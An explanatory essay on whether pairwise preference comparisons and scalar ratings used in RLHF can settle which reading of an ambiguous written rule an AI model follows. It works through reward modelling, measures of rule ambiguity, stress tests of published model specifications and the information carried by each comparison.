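# Can preference comparisons and ratings resolve ambiguous specifications in AI training?

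## What are preference feedback and an ambiguous specification?

Preference feedback consists of short judgments that people make about an AI model's outputs. A person either picks the better of two answers to the same prompt (a comparison) or gives a single answer a number (a scalar rating). Both are low-bandwidth feedback, meaning that each judgment can carry only a few bits of information. Companies that build chatbots collect many such judgments and train their models towards the answers that people favoured, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

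The same companies also write down what they want. A specification is any statement of what a model should do, such as a user's instruction, a rule, a guideline for the people who judge outputs, or a long public document of principles. Most specifications are written in ordinary language, which can often be read in more than one way. It is an open question whether comparisons and ratings can settle which reading a model should follow, or only fill in details after someone has chosen a reading by other means.

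### How training on preferences works

The procedure starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers then learn a reward from human preferences and optimise the model against it, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

Developers begin by sampling answers from a language model, which generates each word partly at random and so gives different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Raters then judge the answers. They are usually paid workers who follow written instructions, though developers increasingly use another AI model instead. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, describes the common formats. Some developers ask for a rating of one answer from 1 to 5. More often they show two answers and ask for a preference on a scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie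 to "B much better". In its early work, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for a tie.

Most of this grading is lost before training, because developers record only which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected. Ratings can also be reduced to such pairs. For example, the researchers behind UltraFeedback, a public dataset, paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer may be a poor one, since the label means only that the rater preferred it to the alternative shown.

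Next, the developer fits a reward model, which is a model that predicts a score for any output. The usual assumption is that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two answers have the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability comes to 1 / 1.22, or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the 82% as it was, since only the difference enters the formula, so a score has no meaning on its own.

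Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the raters' choices become probable. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the reward model to lower that loss. With the scores above, if the rater picks answer 1, the loss is 0.20 and the update changes the scores only a little. If the rater picks answer 2, the loss is 1.70 and the update pulls the two scores noticeably closer together.

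Finally, the developer trains the original model with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It aims to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give odd answers that score well but that no rater would like.

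In the standard set-up, the reward model's loss includes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not the specification. The written rule affects the reward model only through the raters, who read it in their instructions and apply it as they understand it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls one such set of instructions, which OpenAI released in 2022, "the spec that actually shapes the labels". Most rater instructions are never published, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects what the raters read.

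### A rule with three readings

Suppose the instructions include the rule "Give balanced answers on contested questions". A rater could take it in at least three ways:

- Reading A: give each side equal space.
- Reading B: give each side space in proportion to the evidence for it.
- Reading C: report the positions that people hold, without judging them.

Developers have adopted rules close to all three readings. Anthropic's stated aim in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, which is close to reading A. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for responses that reflect this principle, according to its *Election safeguards update*. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, models should give each view attention in proportion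 to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This is roughly reading B, except that it counts popularity as well as evidence. Under the same document, models should respond to most moral questions by presenting relevant context without taking a stance, which is reading C. OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026.

Readings A and B often require the same behaviour. One sample prompt in the 2025 document is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", and the approved answer has three sentences on the benefits and three on the drawbacks. That split fits reading A, and it also fits reading B if the evidence on the two sides is about equally strong. A rater comparing this answer with one that has five sentences on the benefits and one on the drawbacks will pick the even answer under either reading, so we can't tell from the choice which reading the rater holds.

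Readings A and B conflict on "Is the Earth flat?", another question that OpenAI uses as an illustration. An answer that follows reading A devotes half its length to the case for a flat Earth, while one that follows reading B devotes nearly all of it to the evidence for a round Earth. A rater who follows A and a rater who follows B will make opposite choices between these two answers.

Reading C is more about whether an answer picks a side than about how much space each side gets. An answer on taxes that gives each side three sentences and then says one of them is right satisfies A but violates C.

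Some raters will object that the rule does not apply to the shape of the Earth because that question is not contested. The objection is reasonable, and it reveals a further ambiguity, since "contested" could mean disputed by anybody or disputed by informed people. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a rater who picks the round-Earth answer may hold reading B, or may hold reading A and think this question falls outside the rule.

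### Ambiguity and uncertainty

For training purposes, a specification is ambiguous when it has two or more readings that require different behaviour in at least one case. The balance rule is ambiguous because readings A and B require different responses to the flat-Earth prompt. Residual uncertainty is uncertainty about what a specification requires that remains after its reading is fixed. If a developer announces that the rule means B, the model still has to learn whether a nine-to-one split in the evidence calls for nine sentences on one side and one on the other, and whether a very weak view deserves any mention.

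The distinction comes from media richness theory, an account of communication in organisations. Its founders, Richard Daft and Robert Lengel, contrasted a lack of information with equivocality, which they defined as the "existence of multiple and conflicting interpretations about an organizational situation" (quoted in *Adaptive cognitive fit*, 2022).

In practice the two problems occur together. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives the example of a request that mentions seniority, which could mean a person's age, their role in the organisation or the date they joined. The paper treats the request as resolved when the user's stated preferences leave exactly one solution, and the preferences it lists include both what seniority means and where the threshold lies. By the definitions above, only the choice between age, role and joining date is specification ambiguity. Once age has been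 chosen, the question of how old someone must be to count as senior is residual uncertainty.

Choosing between readings A and B can be treated as estimating a parameter that runs from 0, for equal space, to 1, for space in proportion to the evidence. A reward model can estimate such a number. A sceptic could reasonably argue that any reading can be rewritten this way, which would make the line arbitrary. But no value of this parameter corresponds to reading C. A learner can only arrive at one of its candidate readings, the set of interpretations it can represent and choose among, and somebody has to supply that set.

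In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues formalize this distinction. They propose modeling a preference in two steps, first settling the context and then judging which answer is better within it. Their "context" covers a user's identity and goals as well as the criterion of judgment, so it is broader than the reading of a rule, but the same two steps apply to an ambiguous rule. They prove that the error in a predicted score difference is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error the model would make given the true context. The second is the gap between its predictions for the true context and for the context it assumed.

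An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms can differ. Suppose that, for the flat-Earth prompt, reading B is correct and puts the evidence-weighted answer 2 points above the half-and-half answer. Given reading B, the reward model would predict a lead of 1.5 points, but it has assumed reading A and predicts −2. The total error is 4 points, of which 0.5 comes from residual uncertainty (2 against 1.5) and 3.5 from the wrong reading (1.5 against −2). Better estimates within reading A would not reduce the 3.5 points.

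Pitis and colleagues also built a dataset of more than 20,000 judgments in which every preference reverses under some alternative context. When the context was a stated criterion, a reward model that was not given the criterion matched the correct label 51% of the time, which is about chance. A model that was given the criterion, and had been trained on data of this kind, reached 98.5%. The 51% follows from the design, since the researchers chose pairs that the prompt alone would not decide. The 98.5% probably overstates how well the method works, because GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, generated the data, and the researchers accepted rather easy cases in exchange for clear ones.

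### Four situations behind an ambiguous rule

Calling a rule ambiguous leaves open why it is ambiguous, and the reason affects what would count as settling it.

The author may have one reading in mind that the learner does not know. For example, someone at a company writes the balance rule, means B, and would say so if asked. In this case of hidden intention, there is a fact about what the person meant, but the learner lacks it.

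A specification can also be ambiguous because its text supports several readings, whatever its author meant. This matters when people work from the text without an author to consult, as raters, outside auditors and later employees often do. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI allows for ambiguity in how its document applies and expects the preamble, which sets out broader goals, to help resolve it. But the preamble is also text, and it may or may not favour one reading.

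An author may also not have decided how a rule applies to a particular case, so there is no intention to discover yet. Perhaps the person who wrote the balance rule was thinking of tax policy and never considered the shape of the Earth. If asked about it, they would have to decide on the spot. People who write long specifications are open about this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as one that changes as the company finds "new cases that require specification".

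Finally, people may read a specification differently, even when each person's reading is definite. Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and no agreement on how to measure it. Even a complete record of what each person means would still contain this kind of disagreement.

One rule can be in several of these situations at once. If a committee wrote it, for example, two members may have meant different things and a third may not have thought about it.

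### The argument against comparisons

There is a simple argument that comparisons are the wrong tool for ambiguity:

1. A comparison selects among outputs within a given interpretation.
2. Specification ambiguity is about which interpretation to use.
3. So comparisons cannot settle specification ambiguity.

This conclusion is intuitively appealing, because a rater who must choose the more balanced of two answers needs some idea of what balance is before choosing, and the click records the choice but not that idea. Pitis and colleagues do not go that far, but they lean toward this conclusion when they suggest that, for ambiguous prompts, developers might do better to pay annotators to specify context than to rank answers.

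The argument is not quite valid without a further premise, that choices made within an interpretation carry no usable information about which interpretation it was. This premise is doubtful in cases of hidden intention. If the person who wrote the balance rule also does the rating and means B, their choice on the flat-Earth prompt is evidence for B, even though they never mention a reading. Pitis and colleagues report that 16 to 32 expressed preferences were enough to infer a persistent context, such as a user profile, quite well. How far this result applies to rules depends on whether the raters share the author's reading, whether the readings diverge on some of the prompts, and whether the right reading is among the candidates.

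An open text gives a reason to doubt the second premise, which treats choosing an interpretation as separate from choosing outputs. Two readings count as different only if they require different behaviour in some case. If people with the authority to do so ruled on every case where A and B diverge, there would be nothing left to interpret, much as a series of court decisions can narrow a vague statute. A defender of the argument can reply that raters lack this authority and see only a few thousand prompts, while the rule has to cover every prompt.

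When the author is undecided, the first premise is the problem, because the author can still click on an option but there is no given interpretation for the comparison to work within. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the standard way of collecting preference data for making people state a preference even between options they cannot compare. In the stylised simulations of *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), learning was much faster when people could report that they were undecided. An undecided author might form a view while choosing, in which case the comparisons would have helped to create the interpretation. The clicks might instead be arbitrary, in which case the premise is false but the conclusion may still be true.

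The first premise is also doubtful because it assumes that all the raters share one interpretation, and they may not. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators as low as about 65% on binary choices, where random guessing would give 50%. Some of that disagreement surely comes from carelessness or from answers that are nearly equal in quality, and some may come from raters who read their instructions differently. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that a developer cannot in general determine from anonymous binary choices whether to average a disagreement away, serve different users differently, or ask more questions. A developer who recorded which rater made each choice might be able to sort the raters into those who follow A and those who follow B, and would then have to decide which group the model should follow.

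## How ambiguous are the written rules given to AI models?

Researchers measure how ambiguous a rule is by asking several interpreters whether particular answers comply with it and checking how often their verdicts differ. By this measure, many rules that developers have written for AI models are quite ambiguous. Adding detail to a rule tends to make interpreters agree more, though not always on what the author meant.

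### Entropy across a panel

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed the idea from law, where reasonable judges can read the same statute differently. They took 56 rules from a list of principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and rephrased each one as a requirement on a response. Five language models then judged whether the responses in real chatbot conversations met each requirement. For every rule and response, the researchers computed the Shannon entropy of the verdicts, a measure of how evenly a panel splits. If a share p of the interpreters think the response complies, the entropy is

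H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With five interpreters, a unanimous verdict gives 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. Only an even split gives the maximum of 1.

Twenty of the 56 rules divided the panel on more than half of the conversations. One of the most divisive was a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which divided the panel more than 85% of the time. This rule is hard to apply to a response such as a soup recipe, which doesn't conflict with humanity's benefit or indicate a desire for it. These figures probably overstate the ambiguity somewhat, because a single dissenting model counted as a division, and the five models were fairly small and may have made mistakes.

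Some of the disagreement came from how the models generally interpreted rules. He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal maxims, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. Without an assigned strategy, all five models leaned towards broad readings, but to different degrees and not on every rule. When the researchers gave every model the same strategy, entropy usually fell on the five most divisive rules. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few strategies lowered entropy.

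### The DELTA score

A related measure, called DELTA, comes from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask each rater two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and then no has a judgment of 1. One who answers no and then yes has a judgment of 0, and one who gives the same answer twice has a judgment of 0.5. If x is the mean judgment across all raters, the ambiguity of the rule on that case is

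4x(1 − x)

Each judgment stands for the probability that the rater would rule in favour of the case. If the average probability across raters is x, the chance that two randomly chosen raters would give conflicting verdicts is about 2x(1 − x). This is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. A rule's DELTA score is the average of this doubled value over all the cases.

Suppose ten raters apply the balance rule to an answer to "Is the Earth flat?" that spends half its length on each side. Two hold reading A (equal space) and think the rule permits the answer. Six hold reading B (space in proportion to the evidence) and think the rule prohibits it. The other two think the question is not contested, so the rule neither permits nor prohibits the answer. The mean judgment is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.3, and the score is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

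This score is the sum of indecision within raters and disagreement between them. Indecision is the average of 4xₖ(1 − xₖ), where xₖ is the judgment of rater k. That expression is 0 for a rater who is sure and 1 for a rater at 0.5, so its average in the example is 0.2. Disagreement is four times the variance of the judgments, which is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 in the example.

The split matters because very different panels can have the same total. Ten raters who all give 0.5 produce a score of 1, and so does a panel with five raters who are sure of reading A and five who are sure of reading B. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra context reduced people's indecision, while deliberation reduced the disagreement between them. However, the indecision part also counts some raters who had made up their minds. The two raters at 0.5 in the example were quite sure that the rule did not apply,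 but their judgments look the same as those of raters who could not decide.

DELTA scores also depend heavily on the choice of cases. The even answer on taxing the wealthy satisfies both A and B, so all ten raters would permit it and the score would be 0. Averaged over the two cases, the balance rule scores 0.42. Adding eight more cases like the tax question would lower its score to 0.08. No single figure can therefore measure how ambiguous the balance rule is, and Dong and colleagues use the scores only to compare rules on the same cases with the same raters.

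Asking people about every case is expensive, so the researchers also had language models invent the cases and stand in for the raters. They compared the two versions on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 American adults judging each policy. The rank correlation between human and simulated scores was 0.48, which is moderate and comes from a single subject area. Asking a language model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much worse. The researchers also built a set of policies in which people disagreed about how to apply the decisively worded ones but agreed on the vaguely worded ones. Direct ratings ranked these in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers designed that set to make direct ratings fail, but it shows that people can disagree about how to apply a rule that sounds clear.

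### Stress-testing a published specification

Companies' published specifications are much longer than the single rules in these experiments, and a longer document might resolve more cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec as it stood in 2025. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had language models write user requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

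The researchers put more than 410,000 requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each answer was then scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI and shared one specification. All five broke it on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues infer that the specification is often the problem when all five models disagree and still break it, since at least one of five different strategies ought to be acceptable if the rules are coherent. That is plausible, although some requests may be hard for every model.

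The evaluators' judgments are more direct evidence of ambiguity. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole specification and judged the same 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or unclear, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two evaluators agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, about 72% on average.

That sounds better than it is, because evaluators who flagged responses at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

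κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, the evaluators flagged 40% of the responses. Two evaluators who each flagged a random 40% would both flag 16% of the responses and both pass 36%, so they would agree on 52%. The actual evaluators agreed on 72%, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, the figure Zhang and colleagues report. The evaluators' agreement was a little under half of the way from chance to perfect.

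The researchers read the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one example, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplies one. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. "Be accurate" can mean avoiding false statements or giving a true overall picture, and the two readings require different behaviour here.

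A case about objectivity is even more similar to the balance rule. When OpenAI models were asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer focused on fairness and another's on the market. Zhang and colleagues consider both answers defensible, but both violated the principle of taking an objective point of view. They doubt that a neutral position always exists in such cases.

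The researchers built the requests to force trade-offs, so evaluators would presumably agree more often on everyday ones. Some of the difficulty also comes from conflicts between rules that are each fairly clear, as when assuming good intentions favours answering and a safety rule favours refusing. But if a document doesn't specify which rule takes priority, the document as a whole still has two readings that require different behaviour.

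### Does more detail help?

The natural remedy for an ambiguous rule is to rewrite it. He and colleagues automated this by having a language model propose revisions and keeping those that reduced disagreement among twelve simulated interpreters, one for each interpretive strategy. Small changes greatly reduced disagreement. The rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.41, which fell to 0.03 when the rule was revised to require that a response "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

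Another revision made a rule clearer but arguably changed its meaning. The original rule said responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised rule said they must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a neutral account of the Roman slave trade satisfies the new rule and arguably violates the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with the rule-maker's intent. A developer could likewise make the balance rule almost perfectly clear by requiring the same number of sentences for each side, even if the rule's writer meant B.

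*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) directly compares agreement with correctness in an experiment. Four language models sorted the conditions in written rules into those that a fixed procedure can check, such as whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. The models did not judge whether anyone had obeyed the rules. The conditions came from the EU's AI Act, from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and from the operating rules of an AI agent that handles credit.

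Rhodes first gave the models a short rubric defining the two categories, then a longer one with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. With the longer rubric, the share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for the FINRA guidance. For the credit agent's rules, the share stayed at 33% because the models started disagreeing on twelve conditions and stopped disagreeing on twelve others.

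On the two regulatory texts, 71 conditions that the models disagreed on under the short rubric became unanimous under the longer one. The unanimous answer was correct on 57.7% of them, slightly better than the 49.3% for a majority vote under the short rubric. The panel was unanimously wrong on the other 30, and in 29 of those the models classified the condition as needing judgment when a fixed procedure would have been enough. Always answering that a fixed procedure was enough would have been correct on 74.6% of the 71 conditions.

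Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones and left the rest of the rubric unchanged. The new version settled a partly different set of conditions, and the unanimous answers were right 75.9% of the time. The choice of examples therefore made more difference than whether the longer rubric was used.

A language model also supplied the reference answers for the regulatory texts, which weakens these results. Findings about classifying rules may also not carry over to applying them. Still, a developer who adds worked examples to the balance rule should probably not take better agreement among raters as proof that they now understand it correctly. If all the examples concern tax and immigration, raters may well decide that balance means equal space for each side, and apply that even to the shape of the Earth.

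### Principles recovered from comparisons

When clear rules are hard to write, one alternative is to collect comparisons first and work out the rules from them, as a method called Inverse Constitutional AI does. A language model takes pairs of answers along with the rater's choices, and condenses thousands of these choices into a short list of principles that would explain them.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how far such a list of principles determines which answer is better. Using three public datasets of comparisons and six language models, they applied each list to new comparisons in different ways. One was to show a language model the whole list and ask it which answer was better. Another was to have a model apply each principle separately and go with the majority. With the same principles, these two methods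 picked the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The first matched the human raters' choices 64.5% of the time, and the second 60.7%.

One reason is that a list of principles does not include a way to combine them. Suppose the list contains "prefer the more balanced answer" and "prefer the more accurate answer". On the flat-Earth prompt, these two principles conflict if "balanced" is taken to mean equal space, and the list does not rank them. A majority vote counts every principle equally. A language model weighs them in its own way, and part of its success at predicting choices comes from that weighing rather than from the principles.

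The wording of each principle also leaves room for interpretation. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 72% of the time. Part of the disagreement is noise, because a single model that judged the same principles twice agreed with itself only about 80% of the time. That noise may also be caused by ambiguity, much like the indecision within a rater that DELTA detects.

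Summarising comparisons as a written rule can bring back the original ambiguity. Suppose raters compared many answers about taxes and consistently chose the even ones. A model that summarises their choices could reasonably write "prefer balanced answers", which is the ambiguous rule we started with. The comparisons gave no reason to prefer A to B, but the summary obscures this because "balanced" covers both.

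Clifford and colleagues improved the lists somewhat by discarding weak principles early and rewriting middling ones using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the language model. But agreement between different models about what a principle favoured barely changed.

### The case for leaving some ambiguity

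The best argument for keeping some ambiguity is that rule writers can't foresee every case. A rule requiring three sentences for each side is clear, but it works badly for a question with five sides or a user who wants a one-line answer. If the rule instead asks for a "balanced" answer, a sensible interpreter can at least adapt. Legislators use broad standards for the same reason, and to leave discretion to the judges and agencies who handle particular cases.

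He and colleagues accept this argument for law but are more wary about AI. Courts that apply a vague statute have precedents, appeals and often a record of what the legislators discussed. The training methods that He and colleagues examined have nothing comparable. Whichever model or rater applies a vague principle decides what it means, and nobody reviews that interpretation.

Dong and colleagues found no evidence for the idea that ambiguity helps people compromise by letting each side read a text in its own way. They studied four online public consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In each, participants fell into two opposing groups, and the researchers scored every statement by its support in the group that liked it less. More ambiguous statements did not score higher.

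They found something similar in an experiment where an AI system drafted joint statements for small groups of British participants who disagreed. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or slightly in favour, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. So the ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents.

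This evidence is indirect. The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, and the ambiguous statements may have differed from the clear ones in other ways. It also concerns members of the public, who had little reason to accept wording they disliked. A committee at an AI company might still find vague wording useful when it has to publish something by a deadline, a possibility Dong and colleagues leave open. Their results do not affect the argument from unforeseen cases.

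### How developers treat the gaps

The leading developers have recently moved towards relying on a model's judgment where their rules run out. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it aims for models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped most of its detailed style rules. A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

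Under this approach, the model's reading of the balance rule would presumably depend on the user. A student preparing both sides of a debate may want equal space for each, while somebody who asks whether the Earth is flat probably wants the correct answer. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but it works only if the model infers the intention correctly. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new document and says it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

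Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, replaced the short list of principles that He and colleagues tested. It is much longer, mostly explains the company's reasons and favours good judgment over strict rules. Where the text needs interpretation, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, in light of its wording, the explanations and the company's broader intentions. He and colleagues gave their panel similar interpretive strategies, and their results suggest that this one should reduce disagreement, though by different amounts for different rules. Two careful readers can still differ about which reading is most coherent.

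Worked examples could narrow the gaps further if they covered the difficult cases. The main new criticism in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the revision, is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. The flat-Earth prompt would illustrate balance better than the even answer on taxes, because readings A and B conflict on it.

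## How much can one comparison or rating tell a model?

A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and raters' errors reduce that considerably. A rating can carry more in theory, but in practice it usually loses much of that advantage. Even so, a modest number of comparisons can pick out one reading of a rule from a long list, if they cover cases where the readings disagree.

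### Bits and errors

A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. A two-way comparison has only two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts this limit among the main weaknesses of comparisons and proposes feedback in words instead. A comparison carries less when the learner can already predict the outcome. If the learner knows there is a 90% chance that the rater will pick answer 1, the choice carries 0.47 bits on average.

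Errors reduce the information further. Suppose a rater picks the wrong answer in a random share e of comparisons. The most that one comparison can then carry, which information theorists call its capacity, is

C = 1 − H(e)

where H is the entropy formula that He and colleagues applied to split panels, with the error rate e in place of p.

| Error rate | Capacity in bits | Comparisons needed per bit, at best |
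|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Rater errors sharply reduce the information in a comparison. When a rater is right three times out of four, each comparison carries less than a fifth of a bit.

Real error rates are hard to measure because there is often no answer key. One approach is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference and made independent errors on both days, an error rate of 20% would produce 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²), and a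 comparison could carry at most 0.28 bits. The true error rate may be lower, since some people may have changed their minds.

It may also be higher, because repeating a question does not reveal consistent mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater will look very reliable even if the developer meant something else.

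Error rates also vary from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. For example, two answers about taxes might both give each side three sentences, while one quotes an invented statistic. Raters in a hurry may split almost evenly between them, and a standard reward model will learn that they are nearly equal in quality.

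Xing derives a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to determine which of two answers is better. For an error probability of at most 5%, the bound is 20 comparisons if each is right 60% of the time, and about 2,000 if each is right 51% of the time. Giving raters more time or better tools may therefore help more than collecting more comparisons.

### Why ratings carry less than they seem to

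A rating on a seven-point scale can carry at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and only if the rater uses all seven points equally often and always gives the intended number. A rater who only gives 4, 5 or 6 can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Noise also reduces the information. Suppose a rater uses the whole scale evenly but gives the intended number only half the time, and is otherwise one point too high or too low (or stays at the end of the scale if there is no further point). The rating then carries about 1.5 bits.

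Raters also use scales differently. One person's 5 may be another's 3, so pooling their ratings can make an answer look better only because its rater was generous. A finer scale does not solve this. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of prompt harmfulness on a 100-point scale, where each rating could in theory carry 6.6 bits. Removing the raters who scored similar items most inconsistently shifted the average rating by 13 points and reversed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

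*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

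Unlike comparisons, ratings indicate whether either item is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to order the items and the ratings on which experts agreed to set the scale. The order probably matters more for choosing between readings of a rule. A rater who holds reading B (space in proportion to the evidence) will favour the round-Earth answer whether they score strictly or leniently.

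### Telling two readings apart

Suppose a learner considers reading A (equal space) and reading B equally likely. A rater compares two answers to "Is the Earth flat?", one that gives each side half the space and one that says the Earth is round. The rater has a 90% chance of picking the answer favoured by whichever reading they hold.

The rater would pick the round-Earth answer with probability 0.9 under B and 0.1 under A. If the rater picks it, the odds in favour of B rise by Bayes' rule from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A second choice of the same kind, on another prompt that separates the readings, raises the odds to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second choice favours A instead, the odds return to even.

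These odds assume that the learner has the right model of the rater. A rater who holds reading A may pick the round-Earth answer because they think the question isn't contested. If 30% of raters who hold A think this, and those raters choose that answer 90% of the time, the probability of the choice under A rises from 0.1 to 0.34, and the odds fall to 2.6 to 1. A question that everyone accepts as contested, but where the evidence strongly favors one side, would be a better test.

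On most prompts, raters would choose the same answer under either reading. On the tax question, raters who hold A and raters who hold B both choose the even answer, so the choice doesn't change the odds between the two readings. The reward model may still learn something else from the choice, such as how clear an answer should be.

If only 2% of prompts separate A from B, a developer who samples prompts at random needs about 100 comparisons to get two informative ones on average. There is a 40% chance that 100 comparisons will include fewer than two, and a 13% chance that they will include none. On average, each comparison provides about 0.01 bits of information about which reading is correct. This figure is low mainly because most of the prompts don't separate A from B, and only a small part of the loss comes from rater error.

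### Twenty questions

Well-chosen questions narrow the possibilities much faster. An error-free yes-or-no answer can rule out half of those that remain, so ten such answers can identify one reading out of 1,024, and twenty can identify one out of 1,048,576.

A short rule could have that many readings if it left twenty independent two-way choices open. In the balance rule, one such choice is what counts as "contested", and another is whether "equal space" means equal numbers of words or of arguments. Each comparison would have to use two answers that differ on one of these choices, or that otherwise split the list of readings in half.

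When raters make errors, a developer needs more comparisons, but not enormously more. Suppose the developer puts each of the twenty questions to raters seven times and takes the majority answer. If raters err independently 10% of the time, these 140 comparisons would give about a 95% chance of getting all twenty choices right. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons.

Low bandwidth alone, then, does not prevent comparisons from selecting a reading. But this conclusion relies on several conditions:

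- The right reading is among the learner's candidate readings.
- Someone can find prompts and pairs of answers on which the candidates diverge.
- Raters notice the difference between the answers.
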